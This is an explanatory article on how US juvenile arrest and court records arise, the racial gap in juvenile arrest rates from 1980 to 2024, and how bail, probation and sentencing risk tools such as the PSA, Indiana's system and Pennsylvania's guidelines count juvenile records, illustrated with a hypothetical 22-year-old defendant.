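# Racial disparities in US juvenile arrests and the use of juvenile records in criminal justice risk tools

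## What a juvenile record is and what a risk tool does with one

A risk tool is a scoring rule that uses facts about a person to estimate how likely a later event is, usually a new arrest. US criminal courts and probation departments use such tools on adults, and some of the tools count events from before the person turned 18. For example, suppose a judge must decide on bail for a 22-year-old man arrested for shoplifting, which determines whether he waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge has the man's risk score. The man has one adult conviction for a misdemeanor, a minor crime, and he missed a court date last year. He was also arrested at 15 after a fight in a park.

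People who study and run these courts disagree about whether the arrest at 15 should raise his score. Race is a large part of the reason, since police arrest Black youth at about three times the rate of white youth. The arrest can raise his score only if someone can find it in a file and the tool's designers have assigned it points.

A juvenile record is any official documentation of an arrest or court case from before a person turned 18, or before the state's own age limit where that differs, as it often has. *The Juvenile Record Myth* (Radice, 2018) described states whose juvenile courts took nobody older than 15 and others that went up to 17, so an arrest at 16 could start a juvenile record in one state and an adult record in another. *Youth and the Juvenile Justice System* (Puzzanchera, Hockenberry and Sickmund, 2022) reports that twelve states have passed laws since 2000 to raise their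 limit.

### From the arrest to the court's decision

The police decide first how to handle the case. An officer who breaks up the fight can warn the boy and send him home, write him a citation (a ticket that orders him to answer the charge later), or book him. Booking means formally processing the arrest, which includes taking fingerprints and entering the arrest on a criminal history record. Officers usually decide after talking to the victim, the youth and the parents and checking the youth's earlier contacts with the system, according to OJJDP's *Case Flow Diagram*, a guide from the federal office for juvenile justice. So an earlier contact can count against a teenager years before anyone assesses him with a risk tool for adults.

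Police can keep a record of a juvenile even when they only give a warning. The legal scholar Jacobs wrote in *Juvenile Criminal Record Confidentiality* that police in most states keep a complete file of their contacts with juveniles and decide for themselves whom to share it with. In the 1970s, New York City officers filled in "contact cards" on young people they only suspected of delinquency. After a class action lawsuit, the department agreed to inform the parents and to destroy each card when its subject turned 17.

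Fingerprints matter more for a later risk score because, as Jacobs explained, no rap sheet (the running list of a person's arrests and convictions) is created without them. Staff who fill in a risk tool work largely from rap sheets. San Luis Obispo County Probation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2021), a set of training slides from California, lists a state database as the source for every case and a second database for local cases. A warning given without fingerprinting will normally not show up there.

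Nearly every state once barred police from fingerprinting most juveniles, but many loosened the rule in the 1980s and 1990s. Jacobs cites a survey that found 40 states explicitly allowed juvenile fingerprinting by 1995. Some states keep juvenile and adult rap sheets in separate databases, while others use one system for all arrests. This information is decades old and the laws have since changed, but differences like these explain why a records check can show quite different histories for two people with the same arrest at 15.

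If the police send the case on, it becomes a referral, which is a complaint to the juvenile court's intake office. Intake officers first check whether the evidence is good enough. They can then dismiss the case, divert it, or file a petition.

Diversion means handling a youth's case without formal court processing. The youth might agree to pay for damage, attend school, keep a curfew or go to counselling, and in most places must admit the act to get this offer. The court dismisses the case if the youth keeps to the agreement. Otherwise, the case may proceed to a petition, which states the allegations and asks for a hearing, nearly always before a judge without a jury. At that hearing the judge may reach an adjudication, a finding that the youth committed the offence and the counterpart of an adult conviction. The disposition comes last and corresponds to a sentence, most often probation.

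Most referrals never get as far as an adjudication. Hockenberry and Puzzanchera (2025), in *Juvenile Court Statistics 2023*, estimated what became of a typical 1,000 delinquency cases in 2023, using data from courts that cover four fifths of the country's juveniles:

- Intake officers handled 476 informally, and 189 of those ended in plain dismissal.
- They petitioned the other 524, and judges adjudicated 240.
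- Of the 240, 163 led to probation and 66 to placement outside the home.
- Judges sent 6 of the petitioned cases to adult criminal court, where a guilty verdict is an ordinary adult conviction.

Among youths 15 and younger, half of all cases led to a petition and 46 percent of petitions led to an adjudication, or about 23 adjudications per 100 referrals. Intake officers petitioned 85 percent of robbery cases but only 45 percent of simple assaults, the likely charge after a fight in a park. The 22-year-old's file therefore probably holds an arrest, perhaps a referral, and no finding that he did anything. That record would count in a tool that uses arrests but not in one that uses only adjudications.

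Each stage of a juvenile case creates its own records. The court opens a file when it receives a referral, and Radice pointed out that if the case goes forward, the probation office and the prosecutor keep nearly identical files. Court files can also contain psychological evaluations and notes from social services. Diversion leaves an intake file with no finding of guilt. An adjudication adds that finding, and a disposition adds the penalty. A dismissal ends the case but does not by itself remove the arrest from the youth's record.

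In 1971, the California Supreme Court considered whether to seal the records of young people whom officials had detained briefly and apparently without good reason. The young people mainly wanted to avoid having to disclose an arrest when they applied to colleges, employers or the military. The court thought sealing was unnecessary because the confidentiality rules of juvenile law could already give them that relief. State sealing and expungement laws can close or erase some juvenile records, though seldom every copy.

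### Why juvenile courts kept their records closed

For most of the 19th century, American courts treated a child who broke the law much as they treated an adult. A child of seven could stand trial, and judges could sentence children to prison or death. In 1899 Illinois set up the first juvenile court, in Chicago. Its legal basis was *parens patriae*, the doctrine that the state may act as a parent toward children whose own parents fail to care for or control them. By 1925 all but two states had juvenile courts.

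The first juvenile court case shows the court's intention. Police had arrested Henry Campbell, who was 11, for larceny. His parents told the judge that others had led him astray and asked that he go to live with his grandmother in Rome, New York. The judge agreed. Puzzanchera and colleagues noted that the judge made no formal adjudication, so none went on Henry's record.

The juvenile court's founders also thought that calling a child a criminal helps to make him one, because he drifts toward others with the same label, loses his law-abiding friends and comes to see himself as the court sees him. Julian Mack, a judge and one of the movement's leaders, wrote in 1909 of "the brand that sticks to [the child] for life". To prevent this, the founders tried to limit who knew about a case. Courts shut out the public and did without jurors, who might talk, and appeal courts printed initials instead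 of names.

The founders of the juvenile courts also replaced the vocabulary of the criminal courts. A defendant became a "respondent", jail became "detention" and prison became a "training school". This is why a finding against a juvenile is still called an "adjudication" instead of a "conviction". A risk tool that counts "prior convictions" may therefore include or exclude juvenile findings, depending on its instructions.

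Confidentiality was never complete. Henry Campbell's hearing was open to the public for political reasons, and opponents in Illinois warned that secret courts might "enslave poor children". By the late 1920s most states had passed laws that limited disclosure, but Jacobs recorded that police, adult courts and other government agencies could still see the information. The laws gave a child real protection from neighbours and employers but much less from a judge in a later criminal case like the 22-year-old's.

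Juvenile records became less protected from outsiders over time. In *In re Gault* (1967), the US Supreme Court called the claim of secrecy "more rhetoric than reality", partly because police and courts were already passing information to the FBI, the military and some employers. Between 1992 and 1997, during a political reaction to youth violence, 47 states changed their laws to make juvenile records and hearings more open.

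### How a points-based tool works

Most risk tools in criminal justice are short point scales simple enough to add up by hand. They are more like checklists than modern AI, although a few were developed with machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail tool designed using data from across the United States, is a good example of how scoring works because its scales are public.

The designers first choose an outcome, the event they want to predict. The PSA has three: missing a court hearing and having the court issue a warrant or something similar, a new arrest before trial, and a new arrest for a violent offence before trial. The last two count arrests rather than offences, so someone who steals while on release counts as a success if he is never caught, and a mistaken arrest counts as a failure.

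Next they collect past cases with known outcomes and search them for inputs, the facts about a person that correlate with the outcome. A pending charge is a useful input if people who had one were arrested again much more often than people who didn't. An input doesn't have to cause the outcome, but it has to occur with it often enough in those cases.

The designers then assign points to each input, with more points for a stronger relationship to the outcome. The table gives the scale for a new arrest and applies it to the 22-year-old. The scale comes from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts use the tool.

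| Input | Points | The 22-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | 2 if 22 or younger | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 3 | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 0 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more | 1 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 | 0 |
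| Total | 0 to 13 | 4 |

The designers grouped the point totals into six bands, and the judge uses the resulting score, from 1 to 6. A total of 3 or 4 points becomes a score of 3, so the defendant's 4 points give him a 3. On a separate scale for missed hearings, he gets 1 point for the conviction and 2 for the missed date, and those 3 points become a score of 4. The scores only place him among past defendants with similar totals, some of whom missed court or had a new arrest, and nobody knows whether he will do the same.

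Where the bands begin and end can matter as much as the points. If he were 23, he would lose the 2 points for age and drop to a score of 2. Utah Courts' *PSA Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) limits the answers to adult history, so under those definitions his arrest at 15 adds no points to this scale. If another tool used the same scale but added one point for any juvenile arrest, his total would rise from 4 to 5 and his score would rise to 4. A man who started with 3 points would gain the same extra point, but his score would not change.

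Finally, the judge receives the score, usually alongside a local policy. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains that each court system adopting the PSA has to write a "release conditions matrix", which matches scores to conditions of release. A score of 3 can therefore lead to different recommendations in two counties. The judge, who makes the final decision, may also depart from the recommendation.

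### Where officials use the scores

Bail tools estimate risk only for the weeks or months before trial. After a conviction, the judge chooses between probation and custody or decides how long a term should be. Risk scores used at this stage usually estimate the chance of a new arrest or conviction over several years.

Probation and parole agencies use risk scores to decide how closely an officer should supervise someone in the community. Oregon's Public Safety Checklist, for example, estimates the chance of a new felony conviction within three years of leaving prison or starting probation. Local agency directors set the cut-offs between low, medium and high risk. One of the checklist's inputs is age at first arrest, which for the 22-year-old is 15 if the agency counts juvenile arrests and later if it does not.

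Youth detention is different because the person is still a juvenile. After the fight in the park, staff might have scored the boy with a risk tool to help decide whether to hold him until his hearing. Judges in most states order detention only when they think a young person is a danger to the community or likely to run away, according to the Annie E. Casey Foundation's *What Is Juvenile Justice?*. Most 15-year-olds could have only a juvenile record, and the juvenile court is using its own files. The dispute over adult tools is about the later use of those files in adult court.

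### How to tell whether a tool works

A tool that fits old cases can still predict poorly on new ones, so agencies test it again on their own defendants. California law requires this. Sacramento County Probation's *SB 36 County PSA Validation 2022* (2022) reproduces the statute's definition of validating a bail tool, which includes measuring its accuracy, its reliability and any "disparate effect or bias" by gender, race or ethnicity.

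Researchers measure bias in several ways, two of which recur throughout the debate. The first is calibration, which means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group. To check this, a researcher might take everyone with a score of 4 and compare how often members of each group had a new arrest. The second is the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the tool rated high risk. This rate depends on the cutoff for "high," which someone has to choose on a six-point scale.

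If the 22-year-old goes home, comes to court and has no new arrest, a high rating would make him a false positive. If the judge jails him because of the rating, nobody can tell whether it was wrong, because he has no chance to miss court or be arrested while on release.

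## The racial gap in juvenile arrests, 1980 to 2024

In 2024, police in the United States made 3,697 arrests for every 100,000 Black juveniles and 1,214 for every 100,000 white juveniles, a Black-to-white arrest ratio of 3.0. The rate was 1,793 for American Indian and Alaska Native juveniles, about one and a half times the white rate, and 362 for Asian juveniles, less than a third of the white rate. These figures come from *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025), a study of arrests from 1980 to 2024 by the Council on Criminal Justice, a US research organisation.

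The rates are based on about 195,000 arrests of Black juveniles and 296,000 of white juveniles. Of roughly 500,000 juvenile arrests in 2024, only about 43,000 were for violent crime (homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault). Another 86,000 were for property crime and 41,000 for drugs. The remaining two thirds were for other offenses, including vandalism and simple assault.

### How researchers rebuilt the series

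OJJDP published national arrest rates by age, sex and race for decades, but the series ended in 2020. The FBI still collects arrest reports from police agencies and publishes two sets of figures. One contains national estimates for each type of offence, adjusted for missing or incomplete reports, but doesn't break them down by age or race. The other includes age and race, but only for agencies that submitted a full year of data.

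The researchers multiplied the national arrest estimate by each group's share of arrests in the detailed tables, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Methodology and Data Sources* (2025). In 2005, for example, agencies with full data reported 445,204 arrests for violent crime, and 12.8 percent were of boys under 18. Applying that share to the national estimate of 603,503 arrests gave about 77,200 arrests of boys. The researchers split arrests by race in the same way, one offence type at a time, then divided the totals by each group's population to get the rates.

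The researchers tested this method against OJJDP's own figures for 2005 to 2020. Their estimates for Black and white youth were higher than OJJDP's until 2009 and then became consistent with them, so they used OJJDP's figures through 2012 and their own from 2013. They left out 2016 because the FBI's online release lacked the necessary tables, and 2021 because many agencies sent no data during a switch to a new reporting system.

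### The ratio and the absolute gap

The Council's researchers give exact rates for the peak years and 2024, but only percentage changes for 1980, 2019 and 2020. The rates for those three years are approximations calculated from the changes. For example, the white rate in 2024 was 1,214, which was 31 percent lower than in 2019, so the 2019 rate was about 1,214 divided by 0.69, or 1,760. The absolute gap in the last column is the Black rate minus the white rate.

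| Year | Black arrests per 100,000 | White arrests per 100,000 | Ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | about 9,900 | about 6,100 | 1.6 | about 3,800 |
| Peak (1995 Black, 1996 white) | 15,355 | 7,649 | 2.0 | about 7,700 |
| 2019 | about 4,350 | about 1,760 | 2.5 | about 2,600 |
| 2020 | about 2,500 | about 1,090 | 2.3 | about 1,400 |
| 2024 | 3,697 | 1,214 | 3.0 | about 2,500 |

*Youth Justice by the Numbers*, a brief from the Sentencing Project, which campaigns against mass imprisonment, lists federal rates of 2,487 and 1,080 for 2020, the final year of the federal series. Their ratio is also 2.3, which supports the arithmetic above.

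Between 1980 and the mid-1990s, the gap between Black and white juvenile arrest rates grew both in absolute terms and as a ratio. Since then the absolute gap has shrunk by about two thirds, while the ratio has risen by half. The two measures moved in opposite directions because the Black rate started much higher. From the peak to 2024, the Black rate fell by about 11,700 arrests per 100,000, compared with 6,400 for the white rate, but this was a smaller percentage decline (76 percent, compared with 84 percent).

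Police now arrest Black youth at about a quarter of the 1995 rate, but the ratio alone does not show this decline and would suggest that matters had steadily worsened for them. If police halved arrests of both groups, the absolute gap would also halve, but a Black teenager's chance of arrest relative to a white teenager's would not change. The absolute gap indicates how many extra arrests Black youth experience, and the ratio indicates how unequal the two groups' arrest rates are.

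Adult risk tools draw on juvenile arrests from many different years, so both measures matter. A defendant who is 22 in 2026 was 15 in 2019, when the ratio was 2.5. A defendant who is 46 was 15 in 1995, when police made more than 15 arrests for every 100 Black juveniles. The ratio was lower in the 1990s, but far more people of both races were arrested before they turned 18. A tool that counts juvenile arrests therefore applies to older and younger defendants whose groups had quite different chances of being arrested as juveniles.

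### Since 2020

From 2020 to 2024, the Black arrest rate rose 48 percent and the white rate 11 percent, so both the ratio and the absolute gap increased. But arrests had dropped sharply in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Compared with 2019, the Black rate in 2024 was 15 percent lower and the white rate 31 percent lower. The ratio rose over those five years because the Black rate fell by less.

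The comparison is little affected by a change in population estimates. The Council on Criminal Justice used one set through 2020 and had to use another from 2022. But the number of arrests, which does not depend on population estimates, rose 41 percent for Black juveniles and 8 percent for white juveniles between 2020 and 2024. If neither population had changed, those increases alone would have raised the ratio from 2.3 to about 3.0.

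Among agencies with complete arrest data for both 2024 and 2025, juvenile arrests fell again in 2025, by 5.0 percent for violent crime and 12.2 percent for property crime (FBI, *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025*, 2026). These totals combine all races, so they don't show whether the ratio rose or fell.

### Limits of the arrest data

The national series has no separate figures for Hispanic youth. Police report ethnicity separately from race, so a Hispanic teenager also belongs to one of the four race groups, most often white. If Hispanic youth have a higher arrest rate than other white youth, including them raises the white rate and lowers the Black-white ratio.

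Court data suggest that the effect on the national ratio is small. Hockenberry and Puzzanchera count Hispanic youth separately in their statistics on referrals, 84 percent of which come from law enforcement. In 2023, juvenile courts received 47.4 referrals per 1,000 Black youth, 15.4 per 1,000 white youth and 15.1 per 1,000 Hispanic youth. The white and Hispanic rates are so close that combining them would hardly change the Black-white ratio of 3.1. The percentage declines since 2005 imply a ratio of about 2.7 in that year, so the ratio has also grown in data that count Hispanic youth separately.

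Arrest rates also count arrests rather than people, so a boy arrested three times in a year adds three to the total. Black juveniles had 3,697 arrests per 100,000 in 2024, but the share who were arrested was below 3.7 percent if any of them were arrested more than once. If repeat arrests are more common in one group, the ratio of people arrested will differ from the ratio of arrests. An annual rate also leaves out how arrests add up during adolescence. A 17-year-old with no arrest this year may have been arrested at 14, and a risk tool for adults could count that arrest.

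Uneven reporting adds more uncertainty. Only 13,286 agencies, about two thirds of the 19,558 enrolled in the FBI's programme, supplied full arrest data for both 2024 and 2025. The Council fills in the rest by assuming that the missing agencies arrest the same mix of people as the others. The estimate for Black youth will be too low if the missing agencies serve places with proportionally more Black residents, and too high if they serve places with proportionally fewer.

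Officers also leave race blank for fewer than 20,000 juvenile arrests a year. The number rose noticeably in 2022, and the Council on Criminal Justice suggested possible reasons, such as uncertainty over how to record multiracial youth. The researchers excluded these arrests when calculating each group's share. Even if all of them involved white youth, the 2024 ratio would stay well above 2.5.

These weaknesses make small changes in the ratio hard to interpret, but they are too minor to explain a threefold difference. The ratio alone cannot show how much of that difference comes from behaviour and how much from policing.

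### California, Massachusetts and Wisconsin

The ratio of Black to white youth arrest rates is much larger in California than in the country as a whole. According to the California Office of Youth and Community Restoration's *Understanding California's Youth Arrest Trends* (2025), Black youth aged 14 to 17 were arrested at about 2.5 times the rate of white youth in 2000 and 5.7 times in 2024. The ratio of Hispanic to white arrest rates rose from 1.1 to 1.5. Total youth arrests fell 84 percent over the same period, from 203,558 to 32,325. Nationally, the Black-white ratio also grew as arrests fell steeply.

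Much of the increase in California's gap came after 2010. In *The Continued Criminalization of Black Youth*, Mendiola Ross (2026) used the state's arrest data for everyone under 18 and found that the Black arrest rate was three times the white rate in 2010 and more than five times in 2024. The Black rate rose from 859 per 100,000 in 2021 to 1,527 in 2024. These rates look low compared with the national ones because the population includes small children, whom police almost never arrest.

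California's ratio also looks larger because the state counts Latino youth separately from white youth. Latinos make up 52 percent of Californians under 18, and their arrest rate in 2024 was 416 per 100,000. The Black rate was 3.7 times as high. Combining white and Latino youth, which is closer to the national series' method, would lower California's Black-white ratio from 5.7 to about 4, still well above the national ratio of 3.0.

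In Massachusetts, the racial disparity is larger when police start a case with an arrest than when they issue a summons, which orders a youth to come to court. The Massachusetts Office of the Child Advocate, a state watchdog for children's services, reported that Black youth made up 10 percent of the state's 12-to-17-year-olds, 18 percent of summonses and 23 percent of arrests from July 2024 to June 2025. White youth made up 62 percent of the population in that age group, 38 percent of summonses and 34 percent of arrests. Relative to population, Black youth therefore received summonses at about 3 times the white rate and were arrested at about 4 times the white rate.

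The Massachusetts ratio was about 16 for overnight custody after an arrest. Black youth accounted for 39 percent of these admissions and white youth for 15 percent. Race was unknown in 11 percent of arrests, but the arrest ratio would still be about 3 if all of those were arrests of white youth.

In Wisconsin, Black and Native American youth aged 10 to 16 were each nearly three times as likely as white youth to be arrested in 2024, according to *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Wisconsin's Juvenile Justice System*, a report by the Governor's Juvenile Justice Commission. The report's arrest data do not separate Hispanic youth. The Commission counts bookings, citations and any summons that an officer delivers as arrests, so its figures include some cases that Massachusetts would list as summonses. Because the states also use different age ranges, their ratios are better for tracking one state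 over time than for comparing states.

### After the arrest

The disparity continues after arrest, though not at every stage. OJJDP's *Data Snapshot Shows Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Delinquency Cases* (2024) reports that from 2005 to 2022 the referral rate for Black youth was always more than twice that of any other group. The table gives newer figures. Those for the court stages come from Hockenberry and Puzzanchera, and the last row, a one-day count of young people in custody, comes from The Sentencing Project.

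| Stage | Year | Black | White | Hispanic | Black-white ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests per 100,000 juveniles | 2024 | 3,697 | 1,214 | not separate | 3.0 |
| Referrals to juvenile court per 1,000 youth | 2023 | 47.4 | 15.4 | 15.1 | 3.1 |
| Share of referrals without a petition (diversion or dismissal) | 2023 | 40% | 52% | 53% | 0.8 |
| Share of referrals with detention before the outcome | 2023 | 29% | 18% | 28% | 1.6 |
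| Share of petitions that led to adjudication | 2023 | 44% | 46% | 49% | 1.0 |
| Share of petitions that judges sent to adult court | 2023 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.7 |
| Share of adjudications that led to placement outside the home | 2023 | 30% | 24% | 29% | 1.2 |
| Youth in juvenile facilities per 100,000 | 2023 | 293 | 52 | 65 | 5.6 |

The first two rows and the last compare young people in the general population. The other rows compare only those who reached a given stage, so their ratios measure disparity on top of what already existed at referral.

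The gap between the groups is wider when diversion is counted separately from dismissal. Intake officers dismissed a similar share of referrals for each group, 19 percent for Black youth and 18 percent for white youth, but they diverted 34 percent of white referrals and 21 percent of Black referrals. A larger share of referred Black youth therefore faced a petition and possible adjudication.

At the hearing stage, however, judges adjudicated a smaller share of petitioned cases for Black youth than for white youth in every year from 2005 to 2023. The racial differences in detention and transfer to adult court grew over the same period. In 2005, courts detained Black youth in 27 percent of referrals and white youth in 21 percent, and judges sent 0.8 percent of petitioned cases to adult court for both groups.

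Multiplying the rates at each stage gives about 1,260 adjudications per 100,000 Black youth and 340 per 100,000 white youth in 2023, a ratio of 3.7. For placements outside the home, the rates were about 375 and 82, a ratio of 4.6. Most of the difference in placements was therefore already present when the cases reached court.

A risk tool that counted only adjudications would affect far fewer people than one that counted every referral, but those people would be somewhat more disproportionately Black. The Black-white ratio is 3.7 for adjudications and 3.1 for referrals. Because adjudications are much rarer, the absolute gap between Black and white rates is smaller, at about 920 per 100,000 compared with 3,200 for referrals.

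The gap also varies by type of offence. For offences against a person, such as assault and robbery, the referral rate was 18.7 per 1,000 for Black youth and 5.9 for white youth, a ratio of 3.2. Applying each group's mix of offences to its overall rate gives a ratio of about 3.5 for property offences and 1.4 for drug offences.

American Indian youth had a referral rate of 19.8 per 1,000, only moderately above the white rate. But 61 percent of their referrals led to a petition and 32 percent of their adjudications led to placement, the highest shares of any group. Their rate in juvenile facilities was 199 per 100,000, 3.8 times the white rate. A one-day count gives extra weight to long stays, because it includes anyone in custody for the whole year but probably misses someone in custody for a week. The ratios for custody can therefore be higher than those for placement orders even when both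 are accurate.

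## Which risk tools count juvenile records

An arrest at age 15 can add nothing to an adult's risk score or enough to change his risk category, depending on the tool. Some tools exclude juvenile records. Others assign points for a juvenile arrest or adjudication, or use the person's age at first arrest, which can reflect a juvenile arrest even if the tool has no item for juvenile arrests. Tools can differ even within one agency. Probation officers in Indiana use two in a row, and only the second has an item for juvenile arrests.

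### The Public Safety Assessment

The PSA, the bail tool that gave the 22-year-old a score of 3 for risk of a new arrest, ignores his arrest at 15. The rule in Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) is "Do not use a person's juvenile history." This rule also covers missed hearings, so skipping juvenile court at 16 adds no points later. Staff also may not use anything the defendant tells them, so the 22-year-old's score stays the same if he mentions the fight in the park.

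The exclusion depends on which court handled the case, so some events from before a person's 18th birthday still count. Arizona's manual gives the example of a woman convicted as an adult at 17 in a state that has since raised its age limit to 18. Her conviction counts because it was an adult one at the time. A prior misdemeanor conviction adds 1 point on the scale for a new arrest, while someone who committed the same offense at 17 in a state that sent 17-year-olds to juvenile court would get 0 points for it.

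A risk tool that excludes juvenile records still counts a conviction if a juvenile court judge transferred the case to adult court, so it includes a few cases that began in juvenile court.

### Indiana's item for arrests before 18

Suppose the 22-year-old pleads guilty to the shoplifting and an Indiana court puts him on probation. His probation officer may then use the Community Supervision Tool, a 35-item scale scored from 0 to 49. It is one of the tools in the Judicial Conference of Indiana's *Indiana Risk Assessment System* (2010). The University of Cincinnati developed the system, which closely follows its earlier one for Ohio.

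The first item is the most serious arrest under age 18. A misdemeanor adds 1 point and a felony 2. Arrests and citations count even if the case was later dismissed or diverted. Officers leave out status offences, such as truancy and running away, which are offences only for minors. If they know of an arrest but can't tell how serious the charge was, they give 1 point.

The table shows the tool's criminal history section, assuming that the fight led to a misdemeanor charge and that the man's earlier adult conviction ended in a fine.

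| Item | Points | The 22-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious arrest under 18 | 1 for a misdemeanor, 2 for a felony | 1 |
| Prior adult felony convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 0 |
| Prior adult sentence to jail or prison | 1 | 0 |
| Official misconduct while incarcerated as an adult | 1 | 0 |
| Prior adult sentence to community supervision | 1 | 0 |
| Adult supervision revoked for breaking its rules | 1 | 0 |
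| Total | 0 to 8 | 1 |

His only criminal history point comes from the fight at 15. The adult misdemeanor conviction adds no points, because the section counts felony convictions and sentences to custody or supervision. If police had arrested him at 15 for a felony, he would have 2 points, even if the juvenile court had dismissed the case. The tool gives the same number of points for three or more adult felony convictions.

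The other 41 points come from items such as work, schooling, friends, drug use and attitudes. A man with 0 to 14 points is low risk and one with 15 to 23 is moderate. If the 22-year-old had 14 points without the arrest, the extra point would move him to moderate risk and change the recommendation from minimum to regular supervision. If he had 10, he would stay low risk even with the arrest. The manual lists failure rates of 9 percent for low-risk men and 34 percent for moderate-risk men, but these are averages for wide bands, so they don't mean that one point more than triples a man's risk.

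Indiana's officers may never consider the arrest, because they normally start with a four-item screener that covers adult felony convictions, employment, the availability of drugs in the neighbourhood and friends who commit crimes. A man who scores 0 to 2 is low risk and needs no full assessment unless local policy requires one. The 22-year-old has no felony convictions, so without such a policy he would get the full assessment only if the other three items gave him at least 3 points. Whether the fight at 15 counts would therefore depend partly on his job and neighbourhood.

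### Age at first arrest

Indiana's tool for bail and pretrial supervision has no item labelled juvenile. Its first item is age at first arrest, which adds 1 of a possible 9 points if the person was under 33. The University of Cincinnati's *Ohio Risk Assessment System Pre-Trial Tool (PAT)* (2014) has the same item with a limit of 32. The university built the Ohio tools between 2006 and 2009 by testing about 100 factors and keeping those associated with reoffending, according to Stanford Law School (2019).

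Indiana's manual defines an arrest as being taken into custody for a misdemeanor or felony, whatever the outcome, and has no rule on whether an arrest before 18 counts. The next item, on warrants for missed hearings, covers only adult cases. In the suggested interview questions, staff ask how old the defendant was at his first arrest, but they ask about missed hearings "as an adult". Under the manual's plain wording, an arrest at 15 would count, although an interviewer used to adult rap sheets might leave it out.

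Counting the juvenile arrest makes no difference for the 22-year-old. He was under 33 at his first arrest whether it came at 15 or last year, so he gets the point either way. The juvenile arrest matters only for people who had no adult arrest before 33. A 46-year-old whom police arrested once at 15, in 1995, and not again until this week gets 1 point if the old arrest counts and 0 if it doesn't. If he already has 2 points from other items, that point moves him from low to moderate risk.

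The item can therefore affect people three decades after a juvenile arrest, including those who were teenagers when juvenile arrest rates peaked. Nearly every young defendant also gets the point, with or without a juvenile record, so the item does little to distinguish among them.

Staff in Indiana accept the defendant's own account unless official records directly contradict it. A man who reports an arrest at 15 can therefore receive the point even if staff find no record of it, perhaps because a court sealed it. Staff following the PSA's rules would have to ignore his answer.

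Age at first arrest can carry much more weight in other tools. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool* (2013), which has a maximum of 82 points, adds 15 points for a first arrest at 19 or younger, 12 for one between 20 and 24, and 10 for one between 25 and 34. It adds none if the first arrest was at 35 or older, or if the current arrest is the person's first.

If staff count juvenile arrests on that scale, the 46-year-old gets 15 points instead of 0. The 22-year-old's points would rise from 12 to 15 if his first adult arrest came at 20 or 21. The effect is largest for people with a juvenile arrest and no other history, who might otherwise look like first-time defendants.

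Some tools use the age at first conviction instead. Washington State University's *Appendix I STRONG R Item Scoring* (2015) covers STRONG-R, a tool for adults under correctional supervision. In six of its eight scales, a first conviction before 24 raises the score, and the youngest category is "less than 15". Adult courts convict very few children that young, so the category makes sense only if it includes juvenile adjudications. STRONG-R also has a separate section for the juvenile record, so one adjudication can affect more than one item.

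### Sentencing guidelines as simple algorithms

Sentencing guidelines are simple algorithms that, like risk tools, use fixed rules to turn a person's record into a number, but their main purpose is to recommend a sentence, not to estimate the chance of a new arrest. In Pennsylvania, the number is the prior record score, which the Pennsylvania Code's *Prior record score* describes as a measure of both culpability and the risk of reoffending. Under an earlier version, according to Carnegie Mellon University's Block Center, judges looked up the score on one axis of a grid and the seriousness of the current offence on the other to find a standard range of sentences, along with higher and lower ranges for unusual cases.

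The current (eighth) edition of the guidelines sorts earlier offences into four groups: ordinary misdemeanors, ordinary felonies, serious crimes and crimes of violence. The court counts the offences in the most serious group on the person's record. That count determines a category from 0 to 4.

Juvenile arrests never count, and adjudications count only in some cases. The rules ignore anything a child did before 14. An offence at 14 or 15 counts only if the juvenile court expressly found that it was a crime of violence. From 16, ordinary felonies and serious crimes also count. The table applies these rules to the 22-year-old, whose adult misdemeanor conviction puts him in category 1 even without his juvenile record.

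| Juvenile record | Category |
|---|---|
| Arrest at 15, no adjudication | 1 |
| Adjudication for a misdemeanor assault at 15 | 1 |
| Adjudication for an ordinary felony at 15 | 1 |
| Adjudication for an ordinary felony at 16 | 2 |
| Adjudication for a crime of violence at 15 | 3 |

The fight in the park therefore leaves his category unchanged, even if a judge found that he committed misdemeanor assault. A crime of violence at 15 moves him up two categories. For category 3, the guidelines generally recommend confinement of up to twice the base recommendation.

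The older rule, set out in the Pennsylvania Code's *Prior Record Score* for the seventh edition, counted any felony adjudication from age 14, as well as adjudications for certain other listed offences. Under the new guidelines, an ordinary felony at 15 no longer counts.

Adjudications also expire. Those for ordinary felonies stop counting when the person turns 25. Those for serious crimes, and for crimes of violence committed at 14 or 15, stop counting after ten years without a new offence. For a crime of violence committed at 16 or 17, the offence-free period is 15 years. For an adult conviction for a crime of violence, it is 25 years from release. The judge may still consider an expired adjudication when choosing the sentence.

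Maryland's sentencing guidelines have included a juvenile component in their "offender score". MDAC (2018), a University of Maryland research group, studied that component for the state's sentencing commission. Its first question was whether the guidelines should keep counting juvenile records.

### Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument

Pennsylvania also has a risk tool for sentencing, the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, the state body that designed the tool, says it took effect on July 1, 2020. It was still part of the state's regulations in November 2024. Those regulations require a new validation every three years, and the commission's *Reports and Publications* includes one.

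The tool runs from 0 to 18 points and has seven inputs, which the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology* lists:

- age
- gender
- number of prior convictions
- types of prior convictions
- type of current conviction
- more than one current conviction
- prior juvenile adjudication

The commission chose these inputs using data on 131,055 people sentenced from 2004 to 2006. The tool predicts a new arrest within three years that leads to a conviction, while the PSA predicts any new arrest. The commission explained in the Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions* that it used convictions instead of arrests as inputs partly to reduce the tool's racial impact.

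The juvenile item covers any adjudication that the guidelines include in the prior record score. The 22-year-old's arrest therefore adds nothing, and neither would an adjudication for misdemeanor assault. Because the definition refers to the guidelines, the move to the eighth edition also narrowed the risk tool's juvenile item, though its wording stayed the same.

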